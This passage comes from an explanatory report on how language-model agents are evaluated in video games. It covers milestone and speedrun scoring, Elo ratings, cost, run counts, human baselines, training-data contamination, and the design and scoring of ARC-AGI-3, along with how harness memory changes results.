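| All ten crystals that heal the dragon destroyed | 26 h 34 min | 12 of 13 (92%) | 98% |

A Minecraft agent that stopped on reaching the End would score 85% with half the work still to do. A tester can give harder steps more weight, as BALROG does for NetHack using records of human games, but the weights then reflect what those players found hard. A list of milestones also assumes a route, so an agent that finds a way to skip a step may score lower even though it played better.

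Testers can use a game's own points without drawing up a list of what to score, because the game already counts them. But the points reward what the game's designers chose to reward, which may not be what the tester cares about. In NetHack, for example, one agent can go deeper into the dungeon than another and still earn fewer points. Many games also have no maximum score, so points can still separate agents that are all able to finish the game, though the extra points may come from repeating one safe tactic for longer.

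The human-normalised score is one way to average points from different games. Lin and colleagues use another in OmniGameArena, scoring every game from 0 to 1. In the shooting game, 0.4 means that the agent removed 40% of the enemies' total health. In a game about staying on a platform, it means that the agent survived for 40% of the time limit. An average treats these two results as equal, though they may not be equally difficult to achieve. The platform game's score also no longer distinguishes between agents once they can all survive to the time limit.

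### Time to finish

Speedrunners are players who compete to finish a game as fast as possible. In SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues set language-model agents the same challenge in nine games:

- the first level of Super Mario Brothers, Super Mario Land and SuperTux, which are all running and jumping games
- the journey to the first gym in the role-playing games Pokémon Red/Blue and Tuxemon
- one track each in the racing games Mario Kart 64 and SuperTuxKart
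- a maze in the puzzle game Astray
- the first ten turns of the strategy game Civilization I

In the online setting, the agent sees the screen and chooses one action or a few at a time. Three models earned the first badge in Pokémon this way:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time at 60 frames a second | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1.0 |
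| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

All three count equally as completions, although Grok 4.6 took about three times as long as Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 never got that far, so it has no completion time. Testers need a rule for runs like this, because if they average only the finished runs, an agent that quickly finishes two games in ten will look better than a slower agent that finishes every time.

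A finishing time also combines route choice with driving skill. The human record in Mario Kart 64 uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, while every model took the longer route, so the gap between their times doesn't measure how well the models steer. In Civilization I, the goal is to reach turn 10 quickly, which rewards ending turns fast rather than building a strong position.

Fujinuma and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a record is unbeatable without solving the game, so there is usually room for a faster run. But the improvements can become tiny. GPT-5.6 Sol started from an 18,834-frame expert run of Super Mario Brothers and saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second, in 200 turns.

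### Why a slow route held agents back

SpeedrunBench also has two offline settings, in which the agent submits a frame-by-frame list of inputs for the whole run and the software replays it. The agent then learns whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames, or how far it got before failing. It can change the list and try again, usually for 200 turns. The agent starts with nothing in one setting and with a slow but working run in the other.

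One would expect the working run to help, but in SuperTux it mostly did the opposite. The run that the agents received took 9,498 frames. The last column of this table comes from a further experiment, in which the agents could test up to 200 versions per turn before submitting one:

| Model | Frames, starting from nothing | Frames, starting from the slow run | Frames, slow run plus testing |
|---|---|---|---|
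| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Five of the six models that started from nothing found a route, and each route was about four to five times faster than the same model's improved version of the slow run. All seven models that started from the slow run stayed within 12% of it. The pattern was similar in Super Mario Land, where Claude Opus 5 needed 2,835 frames when it started from nothing and 5,385 when it started from a person's 6,017-frame run.

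The likely reason is that a change early in a list of inputs can break the rest of the run. Suppose the character waits for 20 frames near the start of the slow run and the agent deletes the wait. Every later input now happens 20 frames early, so a jump that used to clear an enemy can now hit it. To save a lot of time, the agent would have to rewrite most of the list, and with one attempt per turn it would probably go many turns without a working run. Trimming a few frames is much safer. An agent that starts from nothing has no working run to protect, so it can head straight for the exit.

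The testing experiment supports this explanation. Once agents could try versions without using up a turn, all four left the slow route, including GLM 5.2, which had never found a route by itself. But they also had up to 200 times as many attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from lower risk and how much from more searching.

A finishing time depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the human record in Super Mario Land, but only after 220,000 tested runs over about 114 hours. Under the standard limits, no model reached a record in any game, and the best one took more than twice as long as the record holders on average. A few of the published results aren't the models' own work, because a model that never beat the run it was given receives that run's time as its score for the game.

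### Ratings from matches

In a two-player game, testers can have agents play each other and calculate ratings from the results. Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform, does this for chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a plan to play more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, because the result of a knockout tournament depends too much on a few games.

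Chess ratings usually follow the Elo system, which turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives chess ratings for 39 models, including 1,648 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1,437 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini's rating is 211 points higher, so its expected score per game against GPT-6 Astra is 1 / (1 + 10^(−211/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.30) = 0.77. Over 100 games, it should score about 77 points.

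In the traditional Elo system, a player's rating changes after each game by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how much one game can change the rating. With K at 20, Gemini would gain 4.6 points for beating GPT-6 Astra and lose 15.4 for losing to it. Game Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. It finds the ratings that make the full set of results most likely, so the order of the games doesn't matter.

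Ratings can distinguish good agents as long as some of them beat others, and stronger agents can always join. But a rating only describes a player relative to a pool of opponents. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* sets the lowest-rated model at 0. If a new model joined 150 points below it and was set to 0 instead, every other rating would rise by 150 without any model playing better.

For the same reason, comparing ratings from different tables can be misleading. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 led the first Game Arena chess table in 2025 with an estimated human rating of 1,686. Comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 1,437 doesn't show which model is stronger, because the two scales have different zero points.

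The pool of opponents can change the ranking as well as the ratings. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. Each scores 50% overall, so all three get the same rating. If a second copy of C joins, B usually beats two of its three opponents. Its average rises to 58% and A's falls to 42%, so B now ranks first even though its play hasn't changed. Such cycles are a bigger problem in games where one style counters another than in chess, where a stronger player tends to beat all weaker ones.

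When models play against opponents of fixed strength, their ratings don't depend on which other models take part. *LLM CHESS* (2025) bases its ratings on Dragon 1, a chess program with several skill levels, each of which has an estimated rating on the website chess.com. The models' ratings are only as accurate as those estimates.

*Game Arena* (2026) scores two-player poker by the number of big blinds (a compulsory bet) won per 100 hands, which rewards winning large amounts as well as winning often. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to find the secret werewolves among them, so a player can do everything right and still lose because of its teammates. The benchmark uses a game-theoretic rating for Werewolf, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings in January 2026.

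### Money and tokens

On its own, cost is a useless score, since the cheapest chess player is one that resigns on the first move. Next to a rating, it can change which model looks best. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* shows the average cost per game beside each Werewolf rating, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* lists tokens and cost per turn for chess:

| Model | Chess rating | 95% interval | Tokens per turn | Cost per turn |
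|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 1,608–1,687 | 16,255 | 16.0¢ |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 1,422–1,496 | 11,455 | 4.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 1,400–1,467 | 6,684 | 30.7¢ |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,399 | 1,352–1,438 | 3,436 | 1.2¢ |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash have similar ratings. GPT-6 Astra wrote far fewer tokens, but each turn cost about seven times as much because its tokens are more expensive. Tokens are the better measure of how much a model has to write to reach a decision, but cost matters more to whoever is paying. Dollar comparisons go out of date when prices change, even if the models stay the same. Cost per turn also leaves out game length. At these prices, 40 turns cost $12.27 with GPT-6 Astra and 48 cents with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

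### How many runs are enough

An agent's score varies from run to run, mainly because the game may generate an easier or harder level and a language model may choose differently in the same situation. The variation can be large. In OmniGameArena's escape game, GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 72%, with a spread of 37 percentage points around it. GPT-5.4 averaged 68% with a spread of 4.5 points, so its scores were more consistent.

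The standard error estimates how far an average is likely to be from the one that endless runs would give. It is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. In this made-up example, two agents play the same five seeds:

| Seed | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| 4 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
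| 5 | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| **Average** | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Agent A's scores on the five seeds have a standard deviation of 13.7, so the standard error of its average is 13.7/√5 = 6.1 points. Agent B's standard error is 6.7. If the agents had played unrelated seeds, the standard error of B's 10-point lead would be √(6.1² + 6.7²) = 9.1, and the tester could not tell which agent was better. But they played the same seeds, and a hard level was hard for both. The five differences between their scores have a standard deviation of only 1.9, so the standard error of the average difference is 0.8 and B's lead is clear. Using the same seeds usually helps less than this in practice, because a seed doesn't fix the language model's choices.

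To estimate A's average with a standard error of 2 points, the tester needs about (13.7/2)² = 47 runs. That is easy in a short game. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents*, a text-world test with a limit of 50 turns, reports 650 runs with 13 models for $99.59, or about 15 cents per run. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* estimates that the tokens for that 27-hour run cost $520. Forty-seven such runs would cost about $24,400 and take 53 days if run one after another, and every other model in the comparison would need as many runs.

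Most research teams lack the resources for many repeated runs, so they report one long run or a handful. A single win proves that an agent can win but gives little evidence of how often it does. An agent that wins one attempt in ten has a 10% chance of winning its first.

Even short games can need very large samples when luck plays a large part. Suppose a poker player's results over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. After 10,000 hands, the standard error is still 10 big blinds per 100 hands, which could easily hide a real advantage. Reducing it to 1 takes a million hands. *Game Arena* used 900,000 hands in its poker benchmark, along with methods for reducing the influence of luck. One common method is to deal the same cards twice with the seats swapped.

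Match ratings are uncertain too. The intervals in the chess table come from recalculating the ratings 500 times, each time from a random sample of the results with repeats allowed. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is clear, but the order of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra is not, since each model's rating lies inside the other's interval.

### Which human to compare with

The choice of human reference can matter as much as the agent's own result. According to *LLM CHESS*, the average chess.com user has a rating of 611, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's best-known player, has 2839. One could truthfully call a model rated 700 better than the average player, but by the Elo formula it would score about one point against Carlsen in 220,000 games. Of the models in that 2025 test, only o3 did better than the average user. That average comes from 63 million people who chose to play chess online, so it doesn't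 represent people in general.

A first-time player is the natural reference for a game that is new to the agent, because neither has practised it. ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency by comparing agents with such players. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, its developers say they try new games on people first to make sure that people can do them. In a well-known game, a first-time player is a weaker opponent, since a language model may have read guides that the person hasn't.

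A model's relative score also depends on how practised the comparison player is. GameWorld's best model made 65% as much progress as the novice, but 51% as much as the practised player.

A claim that agents can match skilled people should be tested against an expert, though the result may depend on the skill. In KradleBench, Kradle's Minecraft benchmark of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led overall but a human expert won at combat, which the overall ranking alone would not show.

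The record holder is the most demanding human baseline, and it stays useful after agents pass everyone else. But a record run doesn't always have the same goal as the agent's run. The Pokémon record in SpeedrunBench comes from a run through the whole game in 1 hour, 43 minutes and 40 seconds, and a player aiming only for the first badge might have reached it sooner. Fujinuma and colleagues also give no times for ordinary players, so the results don't establish whether Claude Opus 5's 44 minutes would be slow for a casual player.

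## Well-known games and games made for the test

A language model's training data may include the full solution to a game later used to test the model. Researchers call this contamination. If the model then finishes the game, its score doesn't show whether it worked out the solution or remembered it.

### How a famous game reaches a model

Language models learn from enormous collections of text and often images, much of it from the web. These collections contain several kinds of material about popular games:

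- Walkthroughs list the steps of a solution in order.
- Wikis and forums explain rules, enemies and tactics, including details that players can't see in the game.
- Source code, where the developer has published it, gives the exact rules. NetHack's is public.
- Videos can reach a model as transcripts and comments, or as pictures if the model trained on those too.

How much a remembered guide helps a model depends on what the player has to do. In a text adventure, a walkthrough is a list of typed commands, so a model that remembers it can repeat them. In Super Mario Bros., a guide can show where a hidden block is but not exactly when to press the jump button. NetHack falls between these cases. Its dungeons change from game to game, so no guide can give a route through them, but advice about which food is safe applies in every game.

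A reward-trained agent also knows its game before the test, but it learned by practising. DQN's practice time was published, so readers know where its skill came from. Outsiders usually can't find out how much a language model has read about a game, and the amount varies between games and between models. Practice also taught DQN to connect the picture on the screen directly to joystick moves, whereas reading gives a language model facts that it may not use at the right moment, as GPT-4o's deaths from rotten food in NetHack showed.

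One rough way to check whether a model learned about a game before the test is to ask it to name the game from screenshots, as Lin and colleagues did. But a model can recognise a game without retaining any useful information about it, or fail to recognise a picture of a game whose walkthrough was in its training data. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Cutting the connection prevents this but doesn't remove what the model learned earlier.

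### Keeping a test unfamiliar

The easiest defence against memorisation is to change the levels, as NetHack and Procgen do. This makes a memorised route useless, but a model can still use what it has read about the rules and tactics. A tester can also change the rules, for example by making the coins in a platform game harmful. If the agent's score falls, it may have relied on what it remembered, or the new version may be harder. The tester would need people to play both versions to tell which explanation is right.

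Evaluators can also use a less documented relative of a famous game, such as SuperTux in place of Super Mario Brothers. The two games also differ in their levels and physics, so a lower score in SuperTux doesn't prove that a model had memorised Mario. SuperTux is open source, so its code may be in the training data.

Testers can also keep their games secret. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, lists the lack of a true hidden test set among the weaknesses of earlier work with Atari games. But outsiders can't check secret games for errors, and to test a commercial model, the tester must send the games to the company's servers, where they could leak.

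Keeping test tasks secret offers little protection if they closely resemble public ones. ARC Prize had this problem with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could prepare for them by having a model write similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of examples. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This is the colour code of the ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, but not that Google had generated more of them.

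The remaining defence is to make new games, as Lin and colleagues did for OmniGameArena. Berseth's Agentick generates new layouts for its grid tasks, though some of the tasks, such as Lights Out, are familiar puzzles. New games are expensive to make, and designers have to test them on people to find out how hard they are. They also stop being new once people publish solutions. ARC Prize has released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing its public games, which future models may train on.

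### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, combines new games with hidden test sets. It has 135 games, each a series of at least six levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or select a square. Nothing changes until the player acts. A model gets a prompt to win the game, but no explanation of what counts as winning or what the controls do.

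In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a container and pours paint from it to copy a pattern in the top left corner. A new player sees only coloured squares and has to discover the container, the paint and the goal by trying things.

The designers could use only what they call core knowledge: objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The games' public names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name could give away the goal. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

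The designers checked whether two games were different enough by comparing programs that solve them. Suppose one 200-line program solves game A and another solves game B. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, it would be at least 50% shorter than the two combined, and the designers would treat the games as probably too similar. This check is sensible within a set of games, but nobody could run it against every video game that may be covered in a model's training data.

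ARC Prize also tried to prevent players from winning by luck. In a 2025 preview, it found that random search could beat some of the games. The winning agent, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then concentrated on those. It scored 12.58%. For the final version, software played each game at random for up to a million moves, and ARC Prize required that it beat no level after the tutorial. Other software mapped the states a player could reach in a level and estimated how often random play would win, which could be at most once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorials could be easier. Random play beats the first level of ls20, for example, about once in 355 attempts.

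The games are in three sets:

- 25 public games show people what the test is like.
- 55 semi-private games test commercial models through their companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks.
- 55 fully private games are for ARC Prize's competition, and only a few partners can see them.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. ARC Prize never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. Several developers report similar scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but the foundation does not verify them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ran every game with one model, reran those that scored below 80 with another model or setting, and kept the higher score for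 each game, which raises the result.

### What people could do

ARC Prize tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had no instructions and one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had completed every level.

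ARC Prize therefore calls the games 100% solvable by humans, but only 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) succeeded, according to the counts in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The public games are easier than the rest, and an unfinished level scores zero, so a typical tester would score well below the 100% that represents human performance.

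### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's number of actions,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline is the median action count among people who completed the level on their first attempt. If an even number of people did so, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason or use software tools for any length of time without lowering its score.

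If the median player needed 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 actions scores (20 / 25)² = 0.64, and one that takes 40 actions scores 0.25. Without the square, 40 actions would score 0.5, which ARC Prize considers too generous.

Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In this made-up game, the agent completes four of six levels:

| Level and weight | Median player's actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
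|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.15 (2.25 before the cap) |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | Not reached | 0 |

The weighted total is 1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15 + 4 × 0.64 = 7.51. The weights of all the levels add up to 21, so the game score is 7.51 / 21 = 35.8%. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 / 21 = 47.6%, so extra efficiency can't make up for unfinished levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

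These are the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* differs slightly because it limits h / a to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.

ARC Prize changed two scoring rules after launch. The baseline had been the second-best player's performance, which made luck too important in levels where one early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The maximum level score had been 100%, so a player who was much faster than the baseline on most levels but slower on one could not get full marks. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

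To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect negligible, since a model that finished at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But a model stopped while exploring level 2 also loses the chance to reach later levels, which carry more weight.

### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Scores rose slowly until July, when Zeng and colleagues reported a verified score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which also completed five public games that no model had beaten.

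Since September, ARC Prize has reported two scores for leading models. Its standard harness gives all models the same simple set-up, in which they can carry forward only the notes they write. Its provider adapter also lets a model use its own company's system for retaining earlier reasoning. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
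|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller and cheaper models have not kept up. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, although they solved 61% and 78% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

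### Mistaking a new game for an old one

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. Because GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the standard test, the staff used separate runs that prompted it to explain itself.

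The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not why it mattered. In cd82, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another poured the paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for well-known ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as a version of Breakout and wasted its actions on that theory. In another game, it correctly described a mirror effect but kept returning to other explanations. Exposure to famous games probably lowered the scores here, although contamination usually raises them.

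A third problem was that a model could succeed for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands a game, which supports ARC Prize's decision to give later levels more weight.

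These failures did not last long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six levels of cd82 with OpenAI's own harness.

### Fewer actions than people

With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

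Astra's notes suggest that it did this by reducing each game to a compact description of the objects, their positions and the rules, in a shorthand it made up as it played. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", describes changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had struggled to turn their observations into a correct set of rules. Once a model has the rules, it can work out a solution before it moves.

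Astra learned from less experience than the median player, but the comparison favours the model in some ways. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so Astra could consider many possible moves before making one. People could think ahead too, but they had limited time, and their bonus depended on solving games rather than saving moves. Astra's run also cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

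### The offline competition

ARC Prize also ran a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't call the large commercial models.

Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and an entry called Fields Model came second. The results appeared on December 4, 2026, and nobody claimed the $700,000. Tufa Labs had also won the 2025 preview, but it needed a different approach this time. The team told the podcast host Scarfe that its earlier brute-force method failed once ARC Prize began scoring action efficiency.

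*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That score isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final score. The agent uses an open Qwen model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and runs for up to nine hours. It tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Its training did not use the test games.

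The competitors designed their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores don't show how well the same systems would handle another kind of task. ARC Prize excludes such systems from its official leaderboard for that reason.

### What the rapid rise shows

Models could not have found solutions to the hidden games on the web. The semi-private games could have leaked through company servers, but a high score probably doesn't require a leak, since the competition entries played offline on a more closely guarded set. Scores with the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, so better software around the models can't explain all of the progress. The leading models of late 2026 are much better than those of March at working out the rules of small, unfamiliar puzzle games.

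It's harder to tell whether the models can learn other new things equally well. A company could have trained its model on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and hidden test sets don't prevent this. ARC Prize counts such training as overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. The Decoder suggested that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes of Opus 5's sudden improvement. This remains a guess, because Anthropic had not explained the gain.

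If a model had trained on similar games, its score would measure how well it learns new games of a familiar type, much as CoinRun measures how well an agent handles new levels of a familiar game. The score would still be meaningful, because the model would have to work out the rules of each hidden game, and many of the human testers had presumably played video games for years. To find out whether the ability is broader, testers would have to give the same models new games that are very different.

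ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, so an agent that discovers the rules can predict exactly what each action will do. Few tasks outside games are like this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was also impressed, but he considers the main open question to be how robustly Astra can build such predictive models of games. He expects many problems in open-ended tasks, where an agent can't easily check whether it has succeeded.

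ARC Prize said at launch that a full score would not prove general intelligence, and that it would need new tests as models improved. Some people may still think it has changed its standard, since it had described human-level action efficiency as the condition for beating the test. ARC-AGI-3 now barely separates the best models when they use their own companies' memory systems. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to come up with new ideas.

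## Memory, notes and tools around the model

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model and the games were the same, so most of the gap must come from the software around the model.

### The parts of a harness

A long game soon outgrows a model's context. In July 2026, ARC Prize's harness kept up to 175,000 characters of conversation. One ARC-AGI-3 board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the context could hold at most 42 boards. Many games take hundreds of actions. A harness can deal with the rest in several ways, and most harnesses combine a few of them:

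- Truncation deletes the oldest messages when the context is full. It is simple, but the agent loses whatever it learned at the start, such as what each key does.
- Compaction replaces old messages with a summary. The agent keeps the main points but may lose a detail that only becomes important later.
- Notes are text that the model chooses to save. In one game, GPT-6 Astra noted the coordinates of each control, so it didn't have to find them again. A wrong note can mislead the agent for the rest of the game.
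- A log is a complete record that the harness writes to a file outside the context. Nothing is lost, but the agent needs a way to find the lines that matter.
- A map records places that the agent can no longer see, and a path-finder returns a route across it. The model then doesn't have to plan every step.
- Code execution lets the agent count, search and simulate exactly, which is difficult to do in prose over hundreds of moves.
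- Helper models are extra calls to a language model, each with its own instructions and context. A helper can check the main agent's plan or solve one puzzle without filling the main context.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, because the model had done well in other games. The company examined the model's attempts and found that the harness deleted its private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. If it worked out that pressing a key three times would line up two shapes, for example, it had to work out the plan again after the first press and might reach a different conclusion. The harness also eventually truncated the earliest moves.

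OpenAI built its own version of the harness that retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

OpenAI was defending its own model, and it tested only the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September are stronger evidence, because the foundation ran them itself on the 55 semi-private games. With the standard harness, Astra kept only its own notes, while the provider adapter also retained its private reasoning, in a form that the tester can't read, and used compaction. ARC Prize gives these scores and costs, with the costs rounded here to the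 nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
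| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. When the settings match, the gap between the standard harness and the adapter is smallest at maximum effort and largest at low effort. More reasoning generally helped with the standard harness, except at low effort, where the score was low, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its earlier thinking has to work out the game again at each step, and extra reasoning helps it do so.

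The adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to retain. So how the harness handles the rest of the conversation probably matters a lot too.

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Its runs were about 3.7 times faster in total across public and hidden games. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Better memory saved time here, unlike the ROAR harness that added several rounds of reasoning before each action.

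### Searching a complete log

An agent can keep everything and search it instead of choosing what to keep. PRO-LONG, the logging harness that Fox and colleagues also used in NetHack, does this by adding a log to an ordinary coding agent. In ARC-AGI-3, a log could exceed 320,000 lines.

Fox and colleagues tested the coding agent with and without the log on the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game. Even without the log, the agent could write notes and run code, so the comparison mainly measures what the log adds. With the log, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%, and the average gain across three models was 18 percentage points.

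The log was not much use until the agent could search it with code. GPT-5.5 scored as follows with the log and a growing set of tools:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When agents could only read files, the one with the log did no better than the one without it. With text search, an agent can find every line where the score changed. With Python, it can do much more, such as replay the recorded moves through its own model of the game to find where that model is wrong.

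Notes helped very little when the agent had a complete log. Its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7% when the harness wiped its other files after every call. The agent without a log depended more on its files, and its score fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. A smaller context didn't hurt the agent with the log either. It scored 44.3% when compaction began at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, although that increase could be due to chance.

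How much the log helped depended on the game. In cd82, the board shows most of what the player needs to know, and the agents with and without the log both did well. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze simultaneously. The agent with the log wrote a program for the game's rules and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2%.

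### Writing the rules as a program

PRO-LONG's agents often wrote programs for a game's rules without instructions to do so. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, made this the main task. Their harness gives the model a workspace for a program P with the form

(ô′, z′) = P(z, o, a)

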